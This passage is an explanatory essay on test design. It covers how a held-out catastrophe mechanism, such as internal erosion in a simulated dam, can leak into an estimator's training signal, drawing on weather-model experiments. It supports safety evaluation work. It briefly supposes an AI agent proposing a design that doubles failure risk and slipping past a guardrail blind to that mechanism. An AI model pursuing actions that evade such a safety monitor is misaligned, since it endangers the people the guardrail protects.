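# How held-out catastrophe mechanisms leak into training, and how to keep them out

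## What a held-out catastrophe mechanism is and when it has leaked

A held-out catastrophe mechanism is a cause of disaster in a simulated world that the designers keep out of an AI system's training, to test whether the system can still estimate how likely the disaster is. The simulation is a *synthetic world*, whose builders wrote its causal rules and so know the true probability of catastrophe in it. A *catastrophe mechanism* is a causal pathway in that world that ends in the catastrophe. The *estimator* is the AI system being tested, which must estimate the probability of catastrophe. It learns in a *training world* where one mechanism never acts, then gives estimates for a *test world* where that mechanism can act. An estimate close to the truth looks like evidence that the estimator inferred a danger it had never encountered.

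That reading fails if information about the mechanism reached the estimator some other way. The *training signal* is everything that shapes the estimator before the test: data, rewards, pretraining, tuning choices and feedback on scores. The *permitted knowledge* is the information about the world that the test's written specification allows the estimator to have. *Leakage* is any information in the training signal about the held-out mechanism that the permitted knowledge doesn't already imply.

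### A dam with one missing way to fail

A simulated dam, for example, might fail in three ways. Floodwater can run over the top (overtopping), an earthquake can crack the structure, or water seeping through the embankment can carry away soil until a channel opens (internal erosion).

| Mechanism | Chance of failure per year | Training world | Test world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtopping | 0.001 | acts | acts |
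| Earthquake cracking | 0.0005 | acts | acts |
| Internal erosion | 0.004 | never acts | acts |

The three mechanisms act independently, so the dam survives a given year with probability 0.999 × 0.9995 × 0.996, or about 0.9945, and fails with probability about 0.0055. Without erosion, the failure probability would be about 0.0015. An estimator that has learned overtopping and earthquakes perfectly but has not learned erosion will therefore underestimate the failure probability by a factor of about 3.7.

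The builders hold out erosion, so the estimator is never shown a dam failing that way, but they let it know the laws of seepage (how fast water moves through a soil under a given pressure) and of soil strength (how much force the soil withstands before grains start to move). Those laws produce erosion. An estimator that also knows what the dam is made of and how high the water stands behind it could, in principle, work out roughly how often the seepage is strong enough to move the soil. The test is fair because the estimator can infer the risk from what it knows. If the builders had instead hidden a timer in the code that destroys the dam at random, missing it would not be evidence about the estimator's reasoning. How much the specification should permit is a separate design decision.

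### Why a real record cannot do the job

Forecasters usually earn trust through their track record. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the record consists only of years without one, which are poor evidence about small probabilities.

Suppose a real dam with these same rates has stood for fifty years. One forecaster correctly puts its failure rate at 0.0055 a year. Another, who has never thought of erosion, puts it at 0.0015. The correct forecaster gave fifty years without failure a probability of about 76%, and the other gave it about 93%. A standard scoring method rates forecasters by the probability they gave to what happened, so the one who missed erosion scores higher. Such a dam lasts fifty years about three times in four, so the wrong forecaster will score higher about that often.

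The general rule is simple enough to write down. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) derives it for safety tests of AI models in which no harm turns up. Let $p_u$ be the harm rate under the worrying hypothesis and $p_s$ the rate under the reassuring one. Then $n$ harmless trials multiply the odds on the worrying hypothesis by

$$\Lambda_0 = \left[\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right]^n .$$

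With 520 prompts and rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, the ratio is 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence. For a fixed number of trials, the ratio moves closer to 1 as the harm gets rarer. The formula assumes independent trials at a constant rate, which holds by design for the simulated dam but only roughly for a real, ageing one. The two forecasts for the dam differ only by erosion, so the ratio is 0.996 for one year and 0.82 for fifty. It would take about 750 years without a failure to reach odds of twenty to one against the higher forecast.

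A synthetic world avoids this problem. Its builders can calculate the rate of 0.0055 from the rules, or estimate it to within a few per cent by simulating 100,000 years and counting about 550 dam failures. They can then compare the estimator's stated number with the true rate.

Researchers in causal machine learning, who build methods for estimating what an intervention would change, face a similar gap because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the vaccine. In *Position*, Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues (2025) defend synthetic experiments because only these make the right answer fully visible. But they also warn that researchers often design such experiments to show off their own methods, and that a simulation contains only what its designers know how to model, which leaves out "unknown unknowns". The second problem applies fully to the dam, because the builders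 know about the erosion even though the estimator doesn't. A held-out mechanism therefore imitates an unknown danger only from the estimator's side.

In the same paper, Poinsot and colleagues warn that a supposedly known answer may be wrong. RealCause is a tool that fits a generative model to real data and then produces test datasets with a supposedly known causal effect. Its original paper reported an error of 0.17 on a benchmark where the true effect was 4.02. When Poinsot and colleagues kept the random seed fixed and varied the dataset across 100 versions, the mean error was 0.95 and the worst was 9.45. So a builder who fits the world to data, instead of writing its rules, may be scoring the estimator against a wrong answer. These errors were measured on causal effects, not dams, but the problem seems to apply to fitted worlds in general.

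### The proposal behind the test

Much of the interest in such estimators comes from a design called Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose it as an alternative to AI agents, which pursue goals by acting in the world. A Scientist AI has no goals. Its world model generates causal theories that could explain the observed data and weights each by how well it fits the data and how short it is. Its inference machine, a neural network, averages over those theories to estimate how probable an answer to a question is. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm. The action is blocked if that probability crosses a threshold. The plan is to fine-tune an existing large model for this in the short term, and in the long term to train a new one from scratch,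 partly on synthetic data, which should help with dangerous situations that are rare in real data. The system is still in development. LawZero (2026), the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components.

A guardrail of this kind is only as good as the probabilities it assigns to harms that have not happened yet, and the theory so far leaves open whether those probabilities are accurate. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound multiplies two quantities: the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss before training starts, and the factor by which training can raise that share. The paper argues that both should be small,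 though neither can be computed directly in practice. The theorem measures danger using the ideal Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that a perfect reasoner would hold given the available data, so it leaves out any hazard that this reasoner would overlook. The paper says that whether the posterior "adequately recognizes the relevant hazards" is a separate question. Where the data leave a harmful mechanism uncertain, the posterior is supposed to carry that uncertainty and the guardrail is supposed to take it into account. A held-out mechanism is one way to test whether a trained network does this.

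In the 2026 design, the guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if an output goes ahead with the log-odds if the system withholds it, and blocks the output when the increase reaches a set threshold. Suppose an AI agent proposes a cheaper construction for the dam that thins the filter layer, which stops soil grains from washing out, and that this doubles the erosion rate from 0.004 to 0.008. The true log-odds of failure in a given year rise by about 0.55. An estimator that doesn't account for erosion gives a rise of exactly zero, so the proposal passes at any positive threshold. A safety margin is much less able to correct this zero than to correct the estimated total, which is low by a factor of 3.7, because multiplying zero by a margin leaves it at zero.

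*AI Safety* (2026) places the same predictor within a wider system of independent verification and operational controls. A held-out mechanism test could be one form of that verification, provided its result is valid.

### How this differs from low-probability estimation

There is a neighbouring research problem with a similar name and a different difficulty. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets it out as follows. Take a model $M$, a distribution $D$ of inputs, and a detector $C$ that flags catastrophic outputs. The task is to estimate

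$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim D}\big(C(M(x))\big),$$

the probability that the model does something catastrophic on an input from that distribution, in cases where the event is so rare that random sampling would never turn it up. (These letters belong to that problem only. $M$ and $D$ mean other things in the definition of leakage below.)

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes experiments on the problem with small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, of one to four layers. In place of a catastrophe, the experiments used a harmless event, in which the model's top prediction for the next token (roughly, the next word) was one particular token, such as "tree". The researchers picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each estimation method as much compute as about 100,000 runs of the model would take. They found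 the true probabilities by running the model about a billion times. Methods that search for inputs likely to trigger the event, and then correct for having searched, did best. A method that uses the network's internal values did worse than these but better than plain sampling.

So low-probability estimation also uses a toy setting with a known answer, but it is hard for a different reason. In Hilton's experiments, the complete model is available, and anyone with enough computing power could run it until the event occurred. The difficulty is the amount of computation this takes. In the dam test, the event is not even very rare, since 100,000 simulated years would contain about 400 erosion failures. The difficulty is that the estimator has no observations from the world in which they happen, so it has to infer a cause. Methods also do not transfer freely between the two problems. Looking inside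 the model is legitimate in low-probability estimation, but an estimator that could look inside the dam simulator would find the erosion routine there, which would defeat the purpose of the test.

### A formal definition of leakage

Leakage exists when

$$I(M; D \mid K) > 0 .$$

$M$ is the held-out mechanism: which one the builders chose, and with what settings. $D$ is the training signal. $K$ is the permitted knowledge. $I$ is mutual information, a quantity from information theory that measures how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and the bar means "given". In words: for someone who already has all the permitted knowledge, does the training signal narrow down what the builders held out? If it does, by any amount, there is leakage. The same quantity in terms of uncertainty (entropy, $H$, in bits) is

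$$I(M; D \mid K) = H(M \mid K) - H(M \mid D, K).$$

$M$ must have more than one possible value. If erosion is the only possible value from the start, there is no uncertainty to reduce, and the formula gives zero even for training data full of eroding dams. Suppose the builders draw the held-out mechanism uniformly at random from four candidates: internal erosion, a slope collapse caused by water pressure inside the embankment, a jammed spillway gate, and a landslide into the reservoir. Overtopping and earthquakes stay in the training world whichever one they draw. The permitted knowledge leaves all four candidates equally likely, so the uncertainty is 2 bits.

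Now the trainers receive log files from the training world. If the files contain an empty column specific to the missing mechanism, such as "pipe diameter" for erosion, the uncertainty falls to zero and the leak is 2 bits. If the files show only whether the mechanism works through water inside the dam, two candidates remain and the leak is 1 bit. If the files look the same whichever candidate the builders drew, the leak is zero.

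Leakage is defined given $K$, the knowledge the estimator is allowed to use. Training data can repeat the seepage equations a thousand times without adding to leakage, because they are part of $K$. An estimator that combines them with soil strength to identify erosion as a serious risk is doing what the test is meant to measure.

The definition has a gap, because mutual information treats anything that can be deduced from $K$ as already known, however hard the deduction. Suppose the training data includes worked calculations of the failure rate for all four candidates, regardless of which one the builders drew. The calculations follow from the permitted laws and do not reveal the draw, so $I(M; D \mid K)$ is zero. But they would still spare a real estimator the reasoning being tested, so a careful specification has to exclude them explicitly. The formula defines leakage but does not provide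 a way to measure it in a trained system, which requires an audit.

### Why a leak inflates the score

Suppose two estimators both give an answer of 0.0055. The first derived it from seepage and soil strength, while the second matched the situation to output from the erosion routine in its training data. Both get the same score, but only the first would be useful for a mechanism that nobody has simulated.

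Partial leaks are probably more troublesome because they produce believable results. Error here is the natural logarithm of the true probability divided by the estimate, so a perfect answer scores 0 and the blind answer scores 1.30. Suppose an estimator cannot infer anything, but leakage lets it recognise the held-out mechanism and recall its rate in four test worlds out of ten. If every world has the dam's numbers, its average error is 0.78. The estimator has no ability to foresee new dangers, and its estimate will be too low by a factor of 3.7 whenever the mechanism has not leaked, but its average error makes it look as if it has some real, limited ability.

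Leaks mostly make an estimator look better than it is, because extra information does not, on average, make a competent forecaster worse. A failure therefore still counts against the estimator even if something leaked, but a pass is only as credible as the evidence that nothing did.

Information about the held-out mechanism can get through by four routes:

- Training world and test world usually share simulator code, and a builder who switches erosion off may leave its variables, side effects or log entries behind.
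- Some feature of the training data can give the mechanism away, such as a dense network of seepage sensors in a world where seepage never harms anything.
- A designer who knows the answer may choose parameter ranges that point to it, for instance by giving most of the dams soils that are just short of washing out.
- An estimator built on a pretrained model has very likely read about internal erosion in engineering texts long before anyone wrote the simulator.

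No published study appears to audit leakage in this exact kind of test, where a catastrophe mechanism is held out of a synthetic world and an estimator must state the probability. This finding is tentative because the test has no settled name, and another field may have published an audit under different terms. The closest evidence comes from intrusion detection, weather forecasting, inverse problems (working back from measurements to their causes) and simulated social science. Researchers in those fields met the same problem earlier, with different stakes, and some of their findings apply to a held-out catastrophe more than others.

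## Deciding what the estimator may know

Before they can look for leaks, the builders need to specify in writing what the training signal must not contain, how they will keep it out, and what the estimator may know instead. "Keep erosion out" is too vague because it leaves open whether the estimator may see a dam that leaks muddy water but survives, or a flood bank on another river with a channel eroded through it. Each of these choices changes what a good score would mean.

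### Four things a builder can withhold

| Withheld from training | Still in training | What a good estimate would support |
|---|---|---|
| Single events: the erosion failures of twenty particular dams | Erosion failures of other dams | The estimator recognises a familiar danger in a new case |
| A range of severity: every erosion channel that grows large | Small channels that clog and stop | It extrapolates from mild cases to fatal ones |
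| A combination: a flood that arrives before earthquake damage is repaired | Floods and earthquakes, separately | It works out how known causes interact |
| A whole mechanism: all internal erosion | Seepage, soil strength, other kinds of failure | It infers a cause it has never met |

Combinations of events are easy to underrate. Suppose that one year in fifty an earthquake lowers the dam's crest without breaking the dam, and repairs take a year. A flood high enough to run over the lowered crest, but not over an intact one, comes one year in twenty. The two coincide with probability 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001 a year, the same rate as ordinary overtopping. Neither event destroys the dam alone, so an estimator that only adds up observed failure rates will assign this combination a rate of zero.

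Most machine learning tests withhold single events, because researchers split their data at random into training and test sets. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) explains why this is not enough for StormGen, an AI model that generates rainstorms. Both sets can contain similarly extreme storms, so a random split cannot show whether the model can go beyond the storms it was trained on. The researchers instead held out storms by severity. They drew a boundary through the combinations of storm duration and peak intensity, and excluded all 96 storm windows beyond it from training, including Hurricane Harvey.

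In the test on the excluded storms, StormGen received each storm's initial rainfall and an instruction to generate from an extreme-storm regime, which had been defined from the training data. It received nothing about the storm's own duration or intensity. The regime label seems reasonable for a model meant to generate extreme storms, but it would reveal much of the answer to an estimator that has to judge whether a catastrophe is likely. So the specification has to cover what the estimator receives during the test as well as what it learns from beforehand.

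### Three ways to keep it out

Builders can switch the mechanism off, so that the erosion routine never runs in training. They can confine training to conditions where the mechanism cannot act, for example by keeping every dam's drains clear enough that seepage never moves soil. Or they can let erosion happen and discard the runs in which it did. Each method has side effects. Switched-off code can leave traces, a confined range can give clues about the danger just outside it, and discarding a run also discards everything else that happened in it.

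The three also differ in what a careful learner should conclude from never seeing erosion. Suppose the builders switch erosion off and the training data cover 10,000 dam-years. If erosion destroyed dams at 0.004 a year, the chance of seeing no such failure would be 0.996^10,000, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. A good statistician would therefore conclude that seepage is harmless in the training world. That conclusion is correct but would be badly wrong in the test world, and penalising the estimator for applying it there would be unfair unless it knew that the two worlds might differ. If the estimator also knows from laboratory data that such seepage moves soil, its training data contradict what it is allowed to know.

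Confining the conditions avoids the contradiction. Dams with clear drains don't erode even under the true laws, so their survival is consistent with a world with or without erosion. If the builders discard runs instead, the estimator should ignore the absence of erosion, which the builders guaranteed, but it can only do so if it is told about the filter. Otherwise it will be misled as badly as if the mechanism were switched off.

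The specification given to the estimator should therefore state that the test world may contain causes of failure that never acted in training. This does not reveal which cause was held out, so with four equally likely candidates, the uncertainty is still 2 bits.

### What happened when researchers removed the strong storms

A filter can look strict and still leave the important information in. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually well-controlled experiment on this. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the training data. The experiment used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state. Feeding each prediction back in produces a forecast of several days. The network learns from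 ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

The lower the air pressure at a tropical cyclone's centre, measured in hectopascals (hPa), the stronger the storm. The team made five training sets from the years 1979 to 2015.

- **Full** kept everything.
- **noTC** left out every moment at which pressure fell below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above, along with a quarter of the samples.
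- **Rand** was the same size as noTC and had the same mix of seasons, but here the team removed samples at random and kept every strong storm.
- **noWP** applied the 988 hPa filter only in the tropical Western Pacific.
- **noNA** applied it only in the tropical North Atlantic.

The team withheld storms by discarding whole samples. Each sample is a snapshot of the whole globe, so removing a typhoon near Japan also removed that moment's weather in Europe. The team also had to drop the two samples before each filtered one, because the later stage of training trains the network to predict two steps ahead. They trained five networks on each set from different random starting weights, 25 in all, and each network took about a week on four graphics processors. Fine-tuning an existing FourCastNet would not have worked, because it had already learned from the strong storms.

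The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that reached Category 5, defined here as pressure below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. For each storm, the team ran every network from 51 slightly different starting states, which gives 5,100 forecasts for each training set tested on all 20 storms. They did this for two start times, one day before the storm crossed 988 hPa and one day after.

The Full and Rand networks followed the storms fairly well but consistently made them somewhat too weak. The noTC networks failed. Starting from the weak phase, they had some skill for about a day, but then the strengthening slowed sharply near 988 hPa and the pressure barely fell below 980. Starting from the strong phase, they forecast that the storm would weaken towards the strengths in their training data. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all the Full and Rand forecasts went below 970 hPa, while every noTC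 forecast stayed above 980 for all five days. A few noTC forecasts of other storms reached 970, but only because the simulation was becoming unstable.

Rand lost as much data as noTC, a quarter of the total, from the same seasons, and did about as well as Full. The smaller dataset and the loss of much of the cyclone season therefore don't explain why noTC failed, which leaves the absence of strong storms as the likely cause. Because the team discarded whole snapshots, they might also have removed something else that tends to accompany strong storms. But the noTC networks matched the others on global weather, on the tracks of the Category 5 storms and on the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms, which makes that explanation hard to believe. These matches also mean that the usual scores did not reveal the failure.

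### A storm missing from one ocean is not missing

The noWP and noNA networks did much better than noTC. They forecast strengthening for every storm tested in the ocean basin the team had filtered, with pressure falling well below 970 hPa for many of them. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, noWP was about as good as Full. Their training data included no strong cyclones from the basin where they were tested, but plenty from elsewhere. Of the material removed for noTC, only about 51% came from Western Pacific storms and about 9% from North Atlantic ones.

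The noTC result shows that FourCastNet needed strong storms somewhere in its training data to forecast Category 5 storms in an ocean where it had never seen anything above Category 2. If the team had run only the basin experiments, those forecasts would have looked like extrapolation from weak storms to strong ones. In terms of the table above, a basin holdout withholds single events while appearing to withhold a range of severity. What a holdout tests depends on everything left in the training signal, so a list of what the builders removed isn't enough to determine it.

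The same experiment also gives a reason not to remove too much. Storms outside the tropics often have central pressures below 988 hPa, and they stayed in the noTC data. The network therefore still trained on extreme values, but these didn't help it forecast tropical cyclones. Sun and colleagues attribute this to different physics. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from rising moist air and the heat released as it condenses, while storms further from the equator grow from contrasts in temperature. Lower pressure also goes with much stronger wind in the tropics, while the link is far looser elsewhere.

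For the dam, the builders should search the training signal for the erosion process wherever it occurs, under any name. If water also carries sand out through flood banks or canal walls, and the estimator sees those collapse, then removing erosion from dams alone is a basin holdout. The builders may decide to keep the flood banks in training, but they would then be testing whether the estimator can apply a known mechanism to a new kind of structure. That is worth knowing, but it is a smaller claim. Violent flows over a spillway can probably stay in the training signal.

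This result may carry over only partly to an estimator of catastrophe probabilities. FourCastNet learns only from past weather and predicts how a storm develops, so the experiment does not test whether a system that knows the relevant laws could estimate the probability of an unseen cause. Sun and colleagues tested one network and one kind of event, and they call extending their results to other models and events speculative. The experiment also withheld a range of severity, which leaves mild cases to learn from, while withholding a whole mechanism removes those cases too. But the lesson about basins depends only on the design of the holdout, so it should apply to any system that learns from data.

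### New records are a weaker test

Most of the more recent work on extreme weather instead tests how well AI models forecast events that break the local record. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 studies and found only a handful that dealt with such records. The most comprehensive is *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), which covers 162,751 cases of record heat over land in 2020 alone. Three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, mostly beat the leading physics-based forecast in ordinary conditions but lost to it on records at nearly all lead times. The AI models also underestimated records more when an event broke the old record by a wider margin.

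Two studies from October 2026 dispute what this means. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) point out that the three AI models learn to minimise squared error, so they forecast the average of the possible futures. That average is necessarily milder than the extremes, so comparing it with a single physical simulation is unfair. When they compared AI models that produce many possible forecasts with a physics-based system that does the same, the ranking for heat reversed. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures lay above every forecast in the physics-based set, against 9% to 17% for Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2.

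Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, add that selecting events because they turned out extreme makes even a perfect forecast of the average look too low. Their comparison also favours the AI models for heat and cold, with mixed results for wind. But for heat far beyond the old records, where they had only 28 cases, WeatherNext 2 beat the physics-based system by 61% on a score that covers all cases and was 18% worse on the 28 record cases. Its advantage came from predicting fewer records that never happened, which is a real skill but a different one from predicting the records that do occur.

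These criticisms don't undermine the FourCastNet experiment. All its networks minimised the same error and were tested on the same storms, so neither the averaging nor the choice of storms can explain why noTC did so much worse than Rand.

The October results also don't show that AI models can forecast a kind of event that was missing from training, because nobody removed any events from the training data. Weather that sets a record in one place may be ordinary in another. In 2024, Dubai had roughly twice as much rain as the regional maximum in the training data, and two AI models forecast it up to eight days ahead. A later study led by Sun, which Messori and colleagues discuss, attributes this success to similar downpours in other regions. This matches the basin result, except that the gap in the regional data occurred naturally. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that a local record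 may resemble conditions the model has seen elsewhere, and Wessel and colleagues don't rule out limits to extrapolation. They recommend removing extreme events and retraining, as Sun's team did.

The same gap affects the newest work on cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) evaluated three such AI models on 178 tropical cyclones, but strong cyclones were in the training data throughout. In 2025, the best model predicted storm positions better than the physics-based system for about 90% of the storms retained for that comparison, though it still tended to underestimate peak winds.

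Reconstructions of real weather can also disagree about which extremes occurred, while the builders of a synthetic world know what happened in it. Wessel and colleagues counted cases of record heat in 2022 in two standard reconstructions and found 622,799 in one and 795,818 in the other, with only 317,268 in common. Messori and colleagues describe an old experiment in a synthetic world, a small set of equations known as Lorenz-63 whose solutions trace a shape with two wings. A neural network trained on the whole shape reproduced it almost perfectly, but when the researchers removed part of the shape from training, the network did very poorly on that part.

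### If the data are silent, is the score only a measure of the prior?

The better the holdout, the more exposed it is to a basic objection. Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that the test world contains the mechanism and $H_0$ the hypothesis that it doesn't. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_0 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_0)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_0)} .$$

If the training data $D$ contain no trace of the mechanism, they are equally likely under both hypotheses. The first ratio on the right is then 1, and the estimator's odds don't change. This is the *evidential screening* argument, which implies that a stated probability reflects only the estimator's prior, meaning what it believed before seeing the data.

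Suppose one estimator starts out 90% confident that dams erode at 0.004 a year, and another only 10% confident. After the same training, the first puts the total failure rate at about 0.0051 and the second at about 0.0019. The true rate is 0.0055, so the first gets a much better score, but only because its designers happened to choose a better prior, not because it reasoned better.

More computing power won't help, because the argument applies even to a perfect reasoner. Nor will a preference for simple theories, which is part of the Scientist AI design, because a theory's simplicity depends on the language used to write it down. If erosion takes 10 more bits to describe in one language than in another, a reasoner that halves a theory's weight for every extra bit will give erosion about a thousand times less weight in the first language. Such differences are limited because a fixed program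 can translate one language into the other, but for very different sets of concepts the limit may be too loose to matter.

The objection is mathematically correct, and it applies to some holdouts. If a hidden random timer triggers the catastrophe, for instance, an estimate could only be correct because the estimator's prior happened to be right.

But most mechanisms consist of parts that also act when nothing goes wrong, so the data can reveal some parts without revealing the whole mechanism, which the argument doesn't account for. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit a planet that has never been hit, because they have measured orbits and gravity many times. Erosion also has parts, including the seepage gradient, which is the drop in water pressure per metre of soil, and the gradient at which grains of that soil start to move. A laboratory can measure the second gradient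 on a bucket of soil, without a dam.

In a simplified dam, the highest gradient each year depends on how badly the drains clog. Drain records show that this gradient follows a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.189. Laboratory tests show that the soil moves at a gradient of 1.0, and erosion that starts in this soil goes on to destroy the dam. The failure threshold is therefore 0.5/0.189, or about 2.65, standard deviations above the mean. The probability of exceeding it is 0.004, which is the true erosion rate, and neither the drain records nor the laboratory tests contain a dam failure. Someone who still insists on $H_0$ would need evidence that soil which moves in the laboratory stays put in the dam.

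Even with no leakage, the knowledge the estimator is allowed to have may imply a lot or a little about the danger. The objection defeats the test if that knowledge implies nothing about the danger, but is much weaker if it implies a fairly precise answer.

For real catastrophes the reply is weaker, because people often disagree about which causes exist and how they fit together. Defenders of the screening argument suggest one solution, which is for the rival sides to agree in advance on an early sign and on whether it should raise or lower the estimate. A builder has to be careful with this, because an early sign can also be a mild case of the held-out mechanism. Cloudy water below a dam, for example, is an early sign of erosion but also mild erosion, so leaving it in the training data means that only severe erosion is held out, not the whole mechanism.

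### What the specification has to leave within reach

Leaving out one measurement can turn a test of reasoning into a test of priors. Suppose the estimator knows the drain records but not the laboratory result, and can only assume that the soil moves somewhere between 0.8 and 1.2. The erosion rate could be anything from about 0.0001 to 0.056, a factor of roughly 500. An estimate of 0.004 would still get full marks, even though the estimator could only have guessed it.

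The specification therefore has to let the estimator infer that the mechanism can exist, what conditions start it, and how often those conditions occur in the test world. It should withhold any example of the mechanism at work and any worked calculation of its rate. Builders can check this balance before training by generating many versions of the world that agree with all the permitted knowledge, calculating the failure rate in each, and looking at the spread. This is better than asking an engineer, whose judgment would be influenced by already knowing that dams erode.

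Whether the estimator gets the laws as equations or has to discover them from measurements also affects what a failure means. If it gets the equations, a failure suggests that it couldn't combine them. If it has to discover the laws, it may have failed to do so, and the builders need a separate check that it learned them. A network can fail to learn a law that is present in its training data. FourCastNet had decades of data in which winds around a cyclone balance the forces acting on the air, yet Sun and colleagues found that its forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre, even after training on the full data.

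For the dam, a specification might read:

- **Level:** the whole mechanism. No channel of any size forms inside a dam, flood bank or canal wall anywhere in the training signal.
- **Method:** confined conditions. The drains of every training dam stay clear enough to keep the gradient below 0.8, a ceiling that the builders must check for hints.
- **Permitted knowledge:** the equations for seepage and soil movement, laboratory tests of each soil, separate records of how drains clog, and the design of the test dam.
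- **Forbidden even though inferable:** worked failure rates for any candidate mechanism.
- **Told to the estimator:** the test world may contain causes of failure that never acted in training.
- **Reference range:** an erosion rate between 0.0035 and 0.0048 a year, which follows from the permitted knowledge if the laboratory tests are accurate to 1%.

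## Removing the mechanism from the simulator

Simulator builders usually write the whole dam model first, including erosion, and then add a setting that turns erosion off for training. No dam in the training world then fails by erosion. But the rest of the program was written on the assumption that dams can fail that way, and some traces of that assumption end up in the training data.

### What a switched-off mechanism leaves behind

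Nobody seems to have measured how often a disabled mechanism shows up in a simulator's output, so the argument below is based on how such programs usually work.

The log files are the first place to look for traces of the mechanism. If they contain a "pipe diameter" column that is always zero, renaming it "variable 17" only partly helps, because the column still shows that the simulator tracks something that never happens. If the column sits between seepage flow and soil type, its purpose isn't hard to guess.

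Failure codes can leave a similar gap. If overtopping is code 1 and earthquake cracking is code 3, there is presumably a code 2. An unused code can also hurt an estimator that has to spread its probability over all the codes. Training penalises any probability on the unused code, so the estimator learns to put almost none there and will probably keep doing so in the test world.

The setting may also skip only the last step, in which the channel reaches the reservoir and the dam breaks. The program then still subtracts washed-out soil from the embankment every year, and the crest sinks by a few millimetres after each year of strong seepage. The crest heights therefore show mild erosion, which the specification forbids.

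Disabling a mechanism can also subtly change the simulator's other events by shifting the random numbers they use. A simulator gets these numbers from a generator that turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence. Suppose each simulated year uses one number for floods, one for earthquakes and one for erosion. If the disabled erosion routine still draws its number, the second year's flood uses the fourth number in the sequence. If it doesn't, the flood uses the third, and the two histories differ from then on. An estimator that sees only the output probably can't tell which happened, though trainers with the code and the seeds could. The bigger problem with skipping the draw is that builders can no longer compare versions with and without erosion run by run.

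Rules for time steps, rewards and stopping can also depend on the mechanism. Erosion calculations need short time steps when seepage is strong. If the program switches from monthly to daily steps whenever the gradient passes 0.7, the log has about thirty times as many rows for those periods, even though nothing happens in them. The builders may also have made the reward count underestimates twice for sandy dams because they expected erosion mostly there. An estimator could learn from either rule that seepage or sand matters, even if the observations themselves don't reveal it.

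### Discarding the runs in which erosion struck

Builders can also leave erosion in the simulator and discard every run in which it destroys the dam. If erosion has a 0.4% chance of destroying the dam each year, this removes 1 − 0.996^50, or about 18%, of 50-year runs.

In the simplified dam, the highest seepage gradient each year follows a bell curve, and erosion starts when the gradient reaches 1.0. Dropping every run in which erosion starts leaves about 8,200 of 10,000 runs, with roughly 400,000 yearly peaks. Around 270 of these peaks lie between 0.99 and 1.00. None lie above 1.00, where the bell curve would put about 1,600.

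A chart of the gradient therefore stops abruptly at 1.0. The water pressure inside the embankment, the load on the spillway gate and the movement of the valley sides all tail off smoothly, so the cut-off identifies erosion among the four candidates, which leaks the full 2 bits. It also reveals the failure threshold. Worst of all, an estimator can get the answer, a yearly erosion rate of 0.4%, without any knowledge of soil. The estimator can fit a bell curve to the remaining peaks and calculate how much of the curve is missing, which equals that rate.

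Shorter runs don't help. With one-year runs, the builders would discard only 0.4% of the data, but the cut-off would be just as sharp and in the same place.

The filter also changes which dams remain. Suppose one dam in ten has bad drains and erodes at a rate of 0.02 a year, while the others erode at about 0.0022, which keeps the average at 0.004. Over 50 years the filter removes 64% of the badly drained dams but only 11% of the others, so the badly drained share falls from 10% to about 4%. If owners who neglect their drains also neglect their spillways, the estimator's rate for overtopping will be too low as well.

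The example specification keeps the gradient below 0.8 in training, and careless code could recreate the cut-off at that value. If the program redraws every value above 0.8, it removes the top 5.6% of the curve and leaves a sharp edge. The edge no longer shows where erosion starts, but it still singles out seepage. It is better to give the training dams cleaner drains. With a mean peak of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.08, for instance, the gradient would pass 0.8 about once in 3.5 million years, so the program would almost never have to redraw a value.

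### Turning off the feedback teaches false physics

Internal erosion destroys a dam through a feedback loop. Water carries off some grains, more water flows into the gap they leave, and the stronger flow carries off more grains. Cutting this loop and leaving everything else alone may seem the least intrusive way to remove the mechanism. The hydraulic gradient would still pass 1.0 now and then, but no channel would grow.

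In 10,000 dam-years of training data, the gradient passes 1.0 about 40 times, and the dam is undamaged each time. These episodes contradict the laboratory tests, so an estimator that relies on its training data will fail the held-out test even if its method is sound.

Another estimator might pass for a bad reason, by inferring from its training data which mechanism the builders disabled. It allows for causes in the test world that never acted in training, and the training data contradict the known laws only in the place that reveals the disabled mechanism.

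Builders can avoid both problems by keeping the gradient below 0.8, as the example specification requires, so that the deleted code would have done nothing. Before deleting the routine, they can run the full program under training conditions and count how often erosion starts. If the count isn't zero, they need to change the conditions, because deleting the routine would only hide the problem.

### The inverse crime

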